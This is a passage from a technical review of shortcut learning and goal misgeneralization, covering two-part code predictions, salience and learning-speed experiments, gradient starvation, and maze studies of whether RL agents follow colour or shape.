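Marty and colleagues predict the network's choice with a two-part code. To send N labels, a sender first describes a model p and then uses it to encode the labels. Leaving out the bits that every model needs, the expected cost is

L(p) + N × KL(p)

L(p) is the length of the model's description, which they estimate from prequential code length. KL(p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits per label that the model needs compared with the best possible predictor. The first term is a fixed cost and the second grows with the data, so a short but inaccurate model is cheapest for small datasets, and a long but accurate one for large datasets. The costs of models 1 and 2 are equal at

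N* = (L₂ − L₁) / (KL₁ − KL₂)

In one setting, the experimenters flip 15% of the labels and make the environments equally common. A model that uses only the digit is right 85% of the time and needs about 0.61 extra bits per label, while a model that uses colour and watermark needs no extra bits. To illustrate with invented lengths, suppose the digit model takes 500 bits to describe, and the watermark model takes 3,550 bits with a small bank and 6,600 with a larger one.

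| Training labels | Digit model | Watermark model, small bank | Watermark model, larger bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,110 bits | 3,550 bits | 6,600 bits |
| 5,000 | 3,550 bits | 3,550 bits | 6,600 bits |
| 10,000 | 6,600 bits | 3,550 bits | 6,600 bits |
| 20,000 | 12,700 bits | 3,550 bits | 6,600 bits |

The network should switch from the digit to the watermark at 5,000 labels with the small bank and at 10,000 with the larger one, so a more complex watermark delays the switch. Marty and colleagues say this in their main text, and the formula supports it, but in the caption of the figure that compares predicted and observed switch points, they write that the switch comes earlier. This is probably a slip, since the preceding sentence in the caption ends with the same words. That sentence is about making a cue less predictive, which does bring an earlier switch. For example, if they flipped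 25% of the labels, the digit model would need 0.81 extra bits per label, and the switch with the small bank would come at about 3,800 labels instead of 5,000.

To test the predictions, Marty and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on datasets of many sizes. They shuffled one cue at a time in the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. They defined the observed switch as the dataset size at which shuffling the new cue began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one. Predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the formula implies a sudden jump. This mismatch arises because each candidate model in the theory uses a separate set of cues, whereas a real network can mix them.

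The correlation covers every configuration, including those where the experimenters changed the noise on the digit or the colour and left the watermark unchanged, so it doesn't measure how well the theory predicts the effect of complexity. A theory that correctly predicted only the effects of noise could still produce a high correlation if noise accounted for most of the variation in switch points.

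Salience is well controlled when the bank size K changes. The watermark always takes up 32 of the 1,024 pixels, and two random patterns differ in about 16 of those 32 on average. As K grows, the rule becomes longer in any reasonable language. Describing how to sort 2K arbitrary patterns into two equal banks takes about 1 bit when K is 1 and about 196 bits when K is 100.

Changing a cue's complexity also changes how fast a network learns it. With K = 1 and equally common environments, a network that sees 1,000 images meets each pattern about 500 times. With K = 100, it meets each one about 5 times, and it cannot memorise a pattern it has not yet seen. Since L(p) also comes from a learning curve, the experiment does not test whether rule length matters when learning speed is held constant. An experimenter could begin to separate the two by drawing a few of the 100 patterns far more often than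 the rest. The full table would be just as long, but the network would learn most of its useful entries sooner.

The design also differs from an ambiguous training set because its competing cues are not equally reliable. When both cues are perfect, as with the parity and the vote, there is no switch point. Most of the configurations behind the 0.976 therefore involve a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy that an agent with a perfect proxy never faces.

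### Whose description length?

Applying the two-part code to Hermann and Lampinen's exclusive-or shows how much the result depends on the choice of language. An easy cue that is right 80% of the time leaves about 0.72 bits per label to encode, and a hard cue that is right 90% of the time leaves about 0.47, so the hard cue saves 65 bits over 256 training examples. Stating the hard rule requires naming two of the 32 inputs, which takes about 9 bits, plus a few more bits for "exclusive-or". Even if stating the easy rule took no bits, the hard rule would give the shorter total by about 50 bits. A model that combines both cues would do better still, but the best such model follows the hard cue whenever they disagree.

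The network preferred the easy cue, so counting symbols gives the wrong prediction. The two-part code gives the right prediction only if the hard rule's description length for this network is at least 65 bits greater than the easy rule's. When description length is measured from the learning curve, the difference could be that large if the network were still at chance on the exclusive-or after about 120 labels. The prediction would then be correct because the exclusive-or is slow to learn, even though it is short to write down.

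## What happens when salience or learning order is varied and the rule stays the same?

Networks rely more on a cue when it is stronger in the input, even if the rule for using it stays the same. They sometimes rely more on a strong cue than on a more reliable one. Learning speed can explain the effect of cue strength, because a stronger cue is also faster to learn, but rule length can't. Changing which feature a network learns first also changes what its hidden layers encode, but the published experiments don't show whether it changes which of two rival cues the network follows.

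### One rule at two strengths

Hermann and colleagues built their synthetic data from two hidden numbers, a "core" value z_c and a "shortcut" value z_s. The sign of each number predicts the label y, which is +1 or −1. They drew each pair of numbers from a bell curve whose centre depends on the label:

(z_s, z_c) ~ N((yμ_s, yμ_c), Σ), where Σ has variances of 1 and a covariance of σ

The means set the predictivity. A value with μ = 1.28 has the right sign 90% of the time, and one with μ = 1.04 has it 85% of the time. The network sees only an input x with 100 entries:

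x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors, and α_s and α_c are the amplitudes. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input. Both rules keep the same form, taking the sign of the input's component along one direction.

The training sets had 3,200 examples, with σ = 0.6 and a core predictivity of 0.9. The shortcut was never more predictive than the core value, but its amplitude was up to 64 times as large. Hermann and colleagues trained their standard network, which had eight layers of 128 ReLU units, with a squared-error loss and averaged ten runs per setting.

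They then tested each network on 900 probes, spread evenly over the possible combinations of z_s and z_c:

reliance = (2/n) × (|Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)|)

Here n is the number of probes and ŷ is the network's decision, which must be coded as 0 or 1 for the score to run from −1 to 1. If the network treats the two classes alike, the score is the share of conflict probes on which it follows the shortcut minus the share on which it follows the core value. Since the two values are correlated, even an ideal classifier uses the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as the network's reliance minus the ideal classifier's.

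When the two values were equally predictive, which is the condition closest to an ambiguous training set, the ideal reliance was zero, but networks favoured the amplified value. When the amplitude was large enough, they were also biased towards a less predictive shortcut.

In the second result, a network can have a positive bias toward the shortcut and still follow the core value on most conflict probes. With a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the best classifier follows the shortcut on about 16% of these probes, a reliance of about −0.67. A network that followed it on 40% would have a bias of about 0.47.

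Amplification also changes slightly more than salience. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so at an amplitude ratio of 64, a unit tuned to the core direction would pick up about six times as much of the shortcut as of the core value. To read the core value, the network has to cancel the shortcut, which takes about six more bits of precision (log₂ 64) in its weights. Counting the symbols in the rule leaves out these extra bits, though they are few compared with the 100 numbers that specify each direction.

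### Deeper networks and bigger objects

Hermann and colleagues kept the data fixed, with an amplitude ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, and found that bias grew with network depth. With equally predictive values and a ratio of 32, networks of ReLU or tanh units (tanh maps any input to between −1 and 1) had a larger bias than linear networks with the same initial weights. The effect of the same amplitude can therefore differ greatly between architectures.

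The test was repeated with images of 224 by 224 pixels, each containing a circle and a square at random positions. The two hidden numbers set the shapes' colours. The circle, which carried the shortcut, covered 400 pixels at first and up to five times as many later. ResNet18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle as it grew. When the circle was four times its original size, the network was biased towards it even when the square was more predictive. Because the circle always carried the shortcut, a general preference for circles could raise the bias at every size, but it could not explain why the bias increased as the circle grew.

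A further experiment used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The researchers enlarged the birds or altered the backgrounds by removing patches, turning them grey, blurring them or adding noise. They trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change. Each change made the networks rely more on the bird in images where the bird and the background did not match.

These changes isolate salience less well than making a circle bigger does. Removing eight of the nine squares of a background may leave too little to tell land from water, which would lower the background's predictivity as well as its salience.

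### Why nesting is a different manipulation

Hermann and colleagues' other way to vary availability is nesting, in which they pass one cue through a random network of tanh layers before adding it to the input. The label still depends on the sign of the hidden number, but the input no longer encodes that number along a straight line. The network being trained has to undo some of the random layers, or at least learn which of their output patterns correspond to each sign.

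Averaged over three runs, networks relied more on the less nested cue. This result bears more on complexity than on salience, because each random layer generally makes the function from input to label longer to describe. Each layer multiplies its input by a 100-by-100 rotation matrix, which takes 4,950 numbers to specify, though a learner may not need all of them.

A weak signal probably did not put the nested cue at a disadvantage. Both cues started with the same amplitude, and the published settings multiply each value by 100 before every tanh. After several layers, nearly every entry is close to +1 or −1, so a deeply nested cue should reach the network at least as strongly as the other. Of the two manipulations, only amplification varies salience while leaving the rule essentially unchanged.

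### The kernel account

To explain the effect of amplitude, Hermann and colleagues approximate a very wide two-layer network by a kernel, which theorists can split into patterns that the network learns at different speeds. For a linear network and this kind of data, only one pattern has an eigenvalue above zero:

φ(x) = ⟨Aμ, x⟩ / ‖Aμ‖²

The vector Aμ has entries a₁μ₁ and a₂μ₂, each cue's amplitude times its mean, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. Anything the network learns is a multiple of this function.

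Next, they ask how the learned function would change if one cue became slightly stronger in the class centres. In the linear case, this only multiplies the function by a constant, so its shape stays the same and the network counts as unbiased. After a further approximation, the ReLU kernel has two patterns with equal eigenvalues. One is the linear pattern above, and the other also depends on the length of the input and its squared cosine with Aμ. Strengthening a cue changes the proportions of the two patterns in the learned function, and so changes its shape.

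The difference in sensitivity between the cues has the same sign as

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

The ReLU network is therefore more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplitude and mean. By this formula, it becomes more sensitive to a cue that is right 85% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time once the first cue's amplitude is about 1.24 times the second's.

The formula gives the direction of the bias but does not reliably predict its size. The difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative, so a small change in amplitude has an extremely small effect. The proof also assumes that examples lie close to their class centres, and it covers only two-layer networks.

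The linear result does not apply to an ambiguous training set. In the formula for φ, each cue contributes in proportion to a²μz. Linear networks could correct for this in the experiments because the two cues often varied independently, so the data determined how much weight each should get. When two perfect cues always take the values +1 or −1 together, the data no longer determine how to divide the weight between them. Gradient descent from zero weights then gives 90% of the output to a cue with three times the other's amplitude, and the network follows that cue whenever the two conflict.

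*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* adds an account of what remains of a fast-learned cue's advantage after training. Its shortcuts arise because most training examples share a cue, not because the cue is strong. The examples form clusters, and for clusters whose centres lie at right angles to each other, a linear network trained with squared error ends up with a weight along each cluster's direction of size

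w_k = π_k m_k / (v + π_k m_k²)

π_k is the share of examples in cluster k, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters have m = 1 and contain 90% and 10% of the examples. Their weights are 0.47 and 0.09 when v = 1, and 0.99 and 0.91 when v = 0.01. The network learns the larger cluster's direction faster in both cases, but that direction ends up with much more influence only when the examples are widely scattered within clusters.

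Amplitude works differently in this formula. Moving a centre away from zero raises the eigenvalue, and with it the learning speed, but beyond a certain distance it lowers the final weight. The paper lists this as a limitation because the eigenvalues may then be a poor guide to influence after training. However, the network's response at the centre is the input times the weight, m_k w_k, which keeps rising with m_k, so a stronger cue still produces a stronger response.

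### Teaching the hard feature first

An experimenter can also keep the inputs the same and change the order in which a network learns. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to report two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. Each feature had its own output, whereas in Hermann and Lampinen's 2020 experiment the easy and hard cues competed to predict one label.

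The networks learned to report both features perfectly on new inputs. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. In a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues reported that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard feature about 5%.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the easy feature was dominant because the network had learned it first. They trained some networks on the hard feature until the networks had mastered it, and only then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still explained more of the variation, so learning order was only part of the reason.

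Another part is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. One network may first detect whether two inputs are both on, while another first detects whether either is on. This intermediate activity is part of computing the hard feature but doesn't match its final value, so the original measure misses it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore counted the variation explained by every combination of the hard feature's inputs (16 combinations for a feature with four inputs). A large gap between the features remained in networks that had learned both together, but it vanished in networks that had learned the hard feature first, where the hard feature sometimes explained slightly more variation than the easy one.

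Learning a feature early doesn't always lead to a stronger representation of it. In one image experiment, residual networks (which have shortcut connections between layers) learned colour fastest and shape slowest, but represented shape most strongly.

These results all concern what a network encodes, but goal misgeneralization depends on which cue it follows. Lampinen and colleagues ran one test of cue choice, in which they trained new classifiers on the hidden layers of trained networks, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. They don't report this test for networks that had learned the hard feature first, so their results don't show whether learning order changes which feature the classifiers use.

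The feature a network learns first does not always remain dominant. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured handwritten digits, with colour as the shortcut. The networks learned colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. Smaller batches, which make each training step noisier, reduced the shortcut bias, while adding noise to the images increased it. The paper also shows theoretically that full-batch training favours the shortcut and small batches favour the core feature, assuming each feature has its own subnetwork.

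A reversal is less likely when both cues are perfectly predictive. But batch size can evidently still affect which cue the model ends up relying on, so an experiment on learning order should hold batch size constant.

### How an early cue blocks a later one

The main proposed mechanism is gradient starvation, in which learning one cue leaves little training signal for another. *Gradient Starvation* illustrates it with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden ReLU units learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only horizontal position, which left many points very close to the boundary. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

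The formal theory starts from a matrix that records how each training example's output would change with each weight. It breaks this matrix into separate directions, which it calls features. Each feature j has a strength s_j, and the trained network has a response z_j* to it. Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i lowers the response to j:

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

The paper's theorem for two features applies when they have different strengths and occur together in some of the examples.

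Hermann and colleagues object that this "strength" mixes predictivity with availability, and a simple linear case supports them. A cue with an amplitude of 1 in each of 1,000 examples has a squared strength of 1,000. So does a cue with an amplitude of 2 that appears in only 250 of them. The two strengths are equal even though the first cue can predict every label, while a classifier using only the second must guess on three quarters of the examples and is right at most 62.5% of the time in a balanced dataset. The theory does keep one aspect of predictivity separate, because whether a cue points to the correct label affects the response but not the strength.

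These results do not transfer easily to ambiguous training sets. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* deals with rare features, whereas both cues in such a set are always present. In the formal theory, features are directions in which the training examples differ. Two cues that always take the same pair of values together form a single direction, so the theorem doesn't describe competition between them. Images of a room with movable tiles also differ in other ways, so the two cues may still count as separate features.

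*Gradient Starvation* also proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, so the network cannot become extremely confident from one cue. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary even when the crescents were farther apart.

The penalty on outputs does not remove every shortcut. Some researchers had blamed shortcuts mainly on max-margin bias, the tendency of cross-entropy training to push examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* proves for linear networks that, as the penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights of the features approach those of a network trained with squared error, which can still favour the shortcut. The paper concludes that max-margin bias is not the only major cause, but how much it contributes remains open.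 Hermann and colleagues' results fit this conclusion, since their networks became biased even when trained with squared error.

### Extractability in language models

Research on language models had already linked the choice of cue to how easily a learner can extract it. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why pretrained models often relied on crude cues after further training on a task, even though small classifiers could extract detailed grammatical features from the same models' internal representations. They proposed that a feature's extractability after pretraining and the amount of evidence in the later training data predict whether a model uses the feature.

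*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the approach to training by reward. It compared how easily a classifier could extract each intended feature and a spurious one, using the description length of the labels averaged over five seeds. A shorter length means the feature is easier to extract. In one sentiment task with the small model GPT-2, the description length was 171 for the spurious feature and 907 for the intended one. In another, it was 897 for the spurious feature and 159 for the intended one. Tasks of the same kind can therefore strongly favour either feature, depending on what the pretrained model already represents well.

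Extractability in this sense is a form of learnability, because the code length is calculated from a classifier's learning curve. A feature may be extractable because it is prominent in the text, because its rule is short, or because the model learned most of it during pretraining.

### A stronger cue is also a faster one

The same overlap affects the experiments on amplitude. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* varied the size of a patch in the corner of handwritten digits from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels and kept the rule for using the patch the same. Larger patches scored higher on the paper's measure of availability, which estimates how fast a network will learn a label, so making the patch more salient also made it more learnable.

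In networks like those of Hermann and colleagues, gradient descent itself links a cue's amplitude α to how fast the network learns the cue, because α affects both the size of each weight change and the effect of that weight on the output.

Amplifying the cue by a factor of α therefore has exactly the same effect as keeping the cue unchanged but multiplying the initial weights on it by α and their learning rate by α². This holds for networks of any depth, as long as the two cues arrive on separate inputs and training uses plain gradient descent without weight decay. At an amplitude ratio of 64, the learning rate for the shortcut is effectively 4,096 times as high.

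Learning speed can't be the only factor in these experiments, because linear networks also learn an amplified cue faster, yet they ended up with little bias when the cues were imperfect. The type of hidden unit affects whether an early lead lasts. But that comparison changes the network, not the cue, so it doesn't show that amplitude has any effect apart from speed.

An experimenter could test this by amplifying a cue by a factor of α and dividing the learning rate of the weights applied to it by α². This would cancel the increase in those weights' effective learning rate and leave only the larger initial signal. If networks stopped preferring the amplified cue, the preference had come from the higher learning rate. If they still preferred it, the experimenter would have to train networks on each cue alone and compare how long they took to learn it, because a larger initial signal can also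 speed up learning in later layers.

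## What have controlled maze experiments shown about which features become goals?

When colour and shape both marked the goal, agents mostly followed the colour in one set of mazes and the shape in another. The outcome depends on details such as the choice of shapes and colours, how the image is fed to the network, and the random seed. These experiments reveal little about description length, and the one that deliberately varied salience probably changed learning speed as well.

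### A goal a few pixels wide

In Langosco and colleagues' second maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, checked what those agents could see. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the network. The largest mazes have 25 by 25 squares, so each square is only two or three pixels wide after shrinking, and a thin object can vanish. In 100 randomly chosen levels, the line was invisible in about 50% and the gem in about 20%.

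This alone would favour the gem. Suppose an agent has no preference, goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random when it sees both or neither. If the two objects vanish independently, only the gem is visible in 40% of levels and only the line in 10%, so the agent reaches the gem 65% of the time. That is well below the 89% in the original experiment, but visibility could explain part of the result. The drawings also did not quite match their names. The line and the gem were different shades of yellow, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

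Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the maze to remove these problems. They used 5-by-5 mazes, in which each square is about 13 pixels wide, and drew the objects in pure colours. They also removed dead ends so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Each training run took 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, and they trained over 1,000 agents.

In most conditions, the researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set both the initial weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels for each pair of objects. To check that agents were still competent, they recorded how many steps each took to reach an object. Trained agents took about 4, and agents moving at random took 96. They also measured how often agents stepped on an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line crossed an invisible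 object about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

### One colour, two signals

The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line against textured backgrounds. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original maze, though several had no preference. But many chose the line when it was green instead of red. If they had learned only "go to yellow", the red and green lines should have been equally unattractive.

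The explanation lies in how the network receives colour. An image enters as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears at full strength in two grids, or channels, and the network can learn to find it through either. Against a black background, the test objects look like this:

| Test object | Red channel | Green channel |
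|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot see the red line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the red channel likewise chooses the gem over a green line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that chose the green line relied on the green channel. That can't fully explain their choice, because the gem is just as bright in that channel. They must also have responded to the shape or avoided the gem's extra red.

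To test the idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured green over red also tended to favour the yellow gem over the red line. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it favoured the gem (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape too.

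The apparent preference for colour therefore came partly from how the images encode colour. People see yellow as one colour, but the network received it as two separate signals and could learn to use either.

The choice between channels is also a rare example of two rules that match in nearly every respect. "Go to what is bright in red" and "go to what is bright in green" are equally long, a yellow line on black is equally strong in both channels, and neither rule is obviously faster to learn. Which channel an agent used seems to have depended on the random seed, and many agents used both. The match was imperfect, since agents that preferred the red line navigated somewhat worse, perhaps because of the colours of the walls or the mouse.

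Replacing the textured backgrounds with black ones changed how strongly the line stood out in each channel. The textures contain more of some colours than others, and with them the agents favoured the gem much more consistently over a red line than over a green one. With black backgrounds, the two tests gave similar results. Changing the background therefore affected the outcome while the rule stayed the same, so this is a variation in salience. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not measure how fast agents learn to use each channel, so learning speed could explain the difference.

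One of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results doesn't fit the channel explanation. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black, which is visible in only one channel, and expected no goal misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain. The same agents chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time, so they may have been avoiding the other colours, as if those objects were walls. Yellow contains green, so some agents may have avoided the yellow line for the same reason.

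### How much the seed matters

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line on black, which is visible in all three colour channels. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Most of the variation they looked for was rare. Only one highly competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, although the gem had the exact training colour. The yellow line had the training shape and lacked only the blue channel, which was evidently close enough to the training object for nearly all the others. Two agents did not favour the white line over the yellow one and seem to have ignored blue. Another had no colour preference and performed well in every test.

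With 1,000 levels per test, chance in the choice of levels shifts a measured preference by only about 1.6 percentage points, so these oddities come from the agents themselves. Their frequency is less certain, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also searched many measurements for unusual agents, so they were likely to find some.

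An experimenter who trained just one agent to reach the yellow line and tested it against a green line could have concluded either that agents follow colour or that they follow shape.

### Twelve objects and two stages of training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the goal object instead of the seed. Their mazes have 8 by 8 squares, and the goal is a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, with one copy for each of the eight red or black objects. Their first analysis used these 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For the second analysis, they added 190 agents whose training could include a distractor, an object that has no effect on the reward, for a total of 298.

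The tests also included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. That makes 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

They first asked whether an agent's choices were consistent. They gave each object a score, so that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

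P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Objects were scored with the method chess federations use to rate players. Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Most agents behaved as if they had a fairly stable ranking of objects they had never seen, although training on a single object does not require one.

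In these rankings, shape usually had a stronger effect than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. But this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Black probably has a weak effect because it is a less predictive cue than red or blue, and salience probably has little to do with it. The walls are also black, and each square has a 20% chance of being a wall, so a typical maze has about a dozen black squares besides the goal.

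Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent that already went to red diamonds valued crosses much less after training on red crosses than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, since the agent could already find the new goal by its colour.

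All of these results come from one seed per training sequence. Brown and Young argue that the many combinations of colours and shapes serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. That is reasonable for averages over all 298 agents, but less so for comparing features after one stage, where each shape appears in only three agents and each colour in four. The two-stage agents do not fully solve this problem, because eight of them started from each first-stage agent and could share any quirk caused by its seed.

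### What the saliency matrix measures

To predict an agent's preferences from its training, Brown and Young use a small model with ten adjustable numbers, w, in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. They describe an object by a list φ of ten features, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The value of the object is

v = φ · Sw

S is the saliency matrix, a 10-by-10 table of constants that is the same for every agent. In the model, the agent reaches the goal with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training changes w to raise this probability, but a term with strength τ rewards some randomness, which stops the value from growing forever. Without distractors, each change in w is proportional to

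(1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

The vector Sᵀφ gives the direction of the change, which stays the same throughout a stage. The factor 1 − τv shrinks to zero as v approaches 1/τ, and learning stops there.

The settings of w that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane, the ten-dimensional equivalent of a flat surface. Sᵀφ is at right angles to the hyperplane, so training projects w onto it, which means moving w to the nearest point on it. A second goal has its own hyperplane, and the second stage projects w onto that one from wherever the first stage ended. Early preferences persist because the second projection changes w only as much as needed to reach the new hyperplane.

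A step in the direction Sᵀφ changes the values of the ten features in proportion to SSᵀφ. Each diagonal entry of SSᵀ therefore gives the rate at which a feature gains value when the goal has that feature, so Brown and Young interpret these entries, but not the diagonal entries of S, as learning rates. They are 8.88 for cross, 4.52 for red, 3.50 for diamond and 1.59 for black. The off-diagonal entries give the rate at which one feature's value changes when the goal has another feature.

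The published matrix shows how these rates determine each feature's share of the credit. The table gives each feature's value as a share of the target 1/τ, assuming that all values start at zero and each stage runs until learning stops.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
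| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

After training on a red cross, the shape has about twice the value of the colour, but after training on a red diamond, the colour has more value than the shape. Training on the diamond first cuts the value of the cross from 0.67 to 0.25, while reversing the two stages leaves it at 0.58. Brown and Young observed the same patterns in their agents.

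The order of training nevertheless explains little of the overall variation. Brown and Young also fitted a version of the model that ignores order by treating both stages as simultaneous, and it achieved 99% of the full model's improvement over random guessing. A version that ignores the first stage entirely achieved only 76%, which suggests that what an agent had trained on mattered much more than when. The comparison includes agents with only one stage, for which order cannot matter. When Brown and Young fitted the models to those agents alone and predicted the two-stage agents, the version without order achieved 91% of the improvement.

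This model does not separate salience from learnability. Brown and Young fitted the matrix to the agents' choices after training, rather than calculating it from the size or contrast of the objects. Calling the cross salient therefore means only that the model needs a high learning rate for crosses to reproduce those choices. The rate might be high because the cross covers more pixels, because the network's filters detect it easily, or for some other reason. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, which Brown and Young cite as an inspiration, has the same problem.

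The learning rates are also inferred, because Brown and Young did not train agents to follow shape alone or colour alone and compare how long each took. Their experiments vary the goal's features and the order of training, but they do not isolate description length, salience or how quickly agents learn each feature on its own.

### Why do the two mazes disagree?

Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to a bias in convolutional networks. Earlier researchers had found that these networks classify objects by shape more than by colour. This bias cannot explain why the results disagree, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek also used a convolutional network. The experiments differ in at least five ways.

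The choice of shapes may be enough to explain the difference between the two studies' results. Brown and Young's agents followed colour when the goal was a red diamond and shape when it was a red cross. If a line is as weak a cue as a diamond, the two studies may not conflict. Neither team trained agents on the other's shapes.

The palettes also differ. In the test of the yellow gem against the red line, the gem matched the training colour in both the red and green channels, while the line matched it only in red. Brown and Young drew red, blue and green with one channel each. How much their agents could distinguish by colour depends on the floor. On a white floor, for instance, a red object would be dark in the green and blue channels, and a blue object would be dark in the red and green ones. An agent using only the green channel would see both as equally dark and could tell them apart only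 by shape.

Low resolution is a good explanation for the agents' preference in the original maze, where an object could shrink to a single pixel with a colour but no shape. It is a poor explanation for the simplified maze, because most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line when squares were about 13 pixels wide, not much smaller than the 16 pixels in Brown and Young's maze.

The networks process those pixels differently. Brown and Young's network begins with 8-by-8-pixel filters that move four pixels at a time. Since each square is 16 pixels wide, every object lines up with the filters in the same way, and one filter can learn to match a quarter of a cross. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used IMPALA, a deeper network that begins with 3-by-3 filters, and their squares line up less neatly with the pixel grid. This might make shape harder to learn, though nobody has tested it.

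Finally, the tests measure different things. The evidence for a colour preference comes mainly from one pair of objects, and the preference weakened when the line was green. Brown and Young average each object's score over many opponents, then over all objects that share a feature, so a strong average for crosses does not guarantee that an agent trained on a red cross will choose a blue cross over a red diamond.

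The two teams' experiments differ in all these respects, so their results don't show which difference is responsible. It is also unknown whether agents trained on Brown and Young's objects would split by seed as the yellow-line agents did.

### When the level decides

An agent might also pursue different goals in different levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) trained agents in a simple environment where the experimenter could specify some goals directly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and the researchers often found the choice between them "inexplicable". They propose that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, as if the level contained a hidden instruction.

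An agent that reaches the gem in half of 1,000 levels may have no preference in any of them, or it may always choose the gem in some levels and the line in others. An experimenter could tell these apart by running each level several times, provided the agent's actions are partly random. If the choice depends on the layout, the same agent could show a different average preference on a test set with different layouts.

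Dorn and colleagues studied what makes an agent switch from one goal to another, not whether a goal's length, salience or learning speed led the agent to acquire it.

### Extra copies of the dish

The gridworlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid most of the complications of colour because the network's input is a stack of 15-by-15 layers, in which each cell is either on or off, rather than a picture. In the maze with the cheese and the dish, one layer marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, while D layers mark the dish. The main experiments used six dish layers, but the researchers also tried other values of D, which is the most direct manipulation of salience in any of these mazes.

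With D = 1, the two goals are exactly symmetric as long as the cheese is on the dish. Swapping the cheese and dish layers would leave every such training level unchanged, so neither cue is stronger or faster to learn on average. In this condition, agents misgeneralized less even when very few training levels separated the cheese from the dish. Some of that apparent robustness could come from agents that respond equally to both objects, since they would go to whichever was closer and still get the cheese about half the time.

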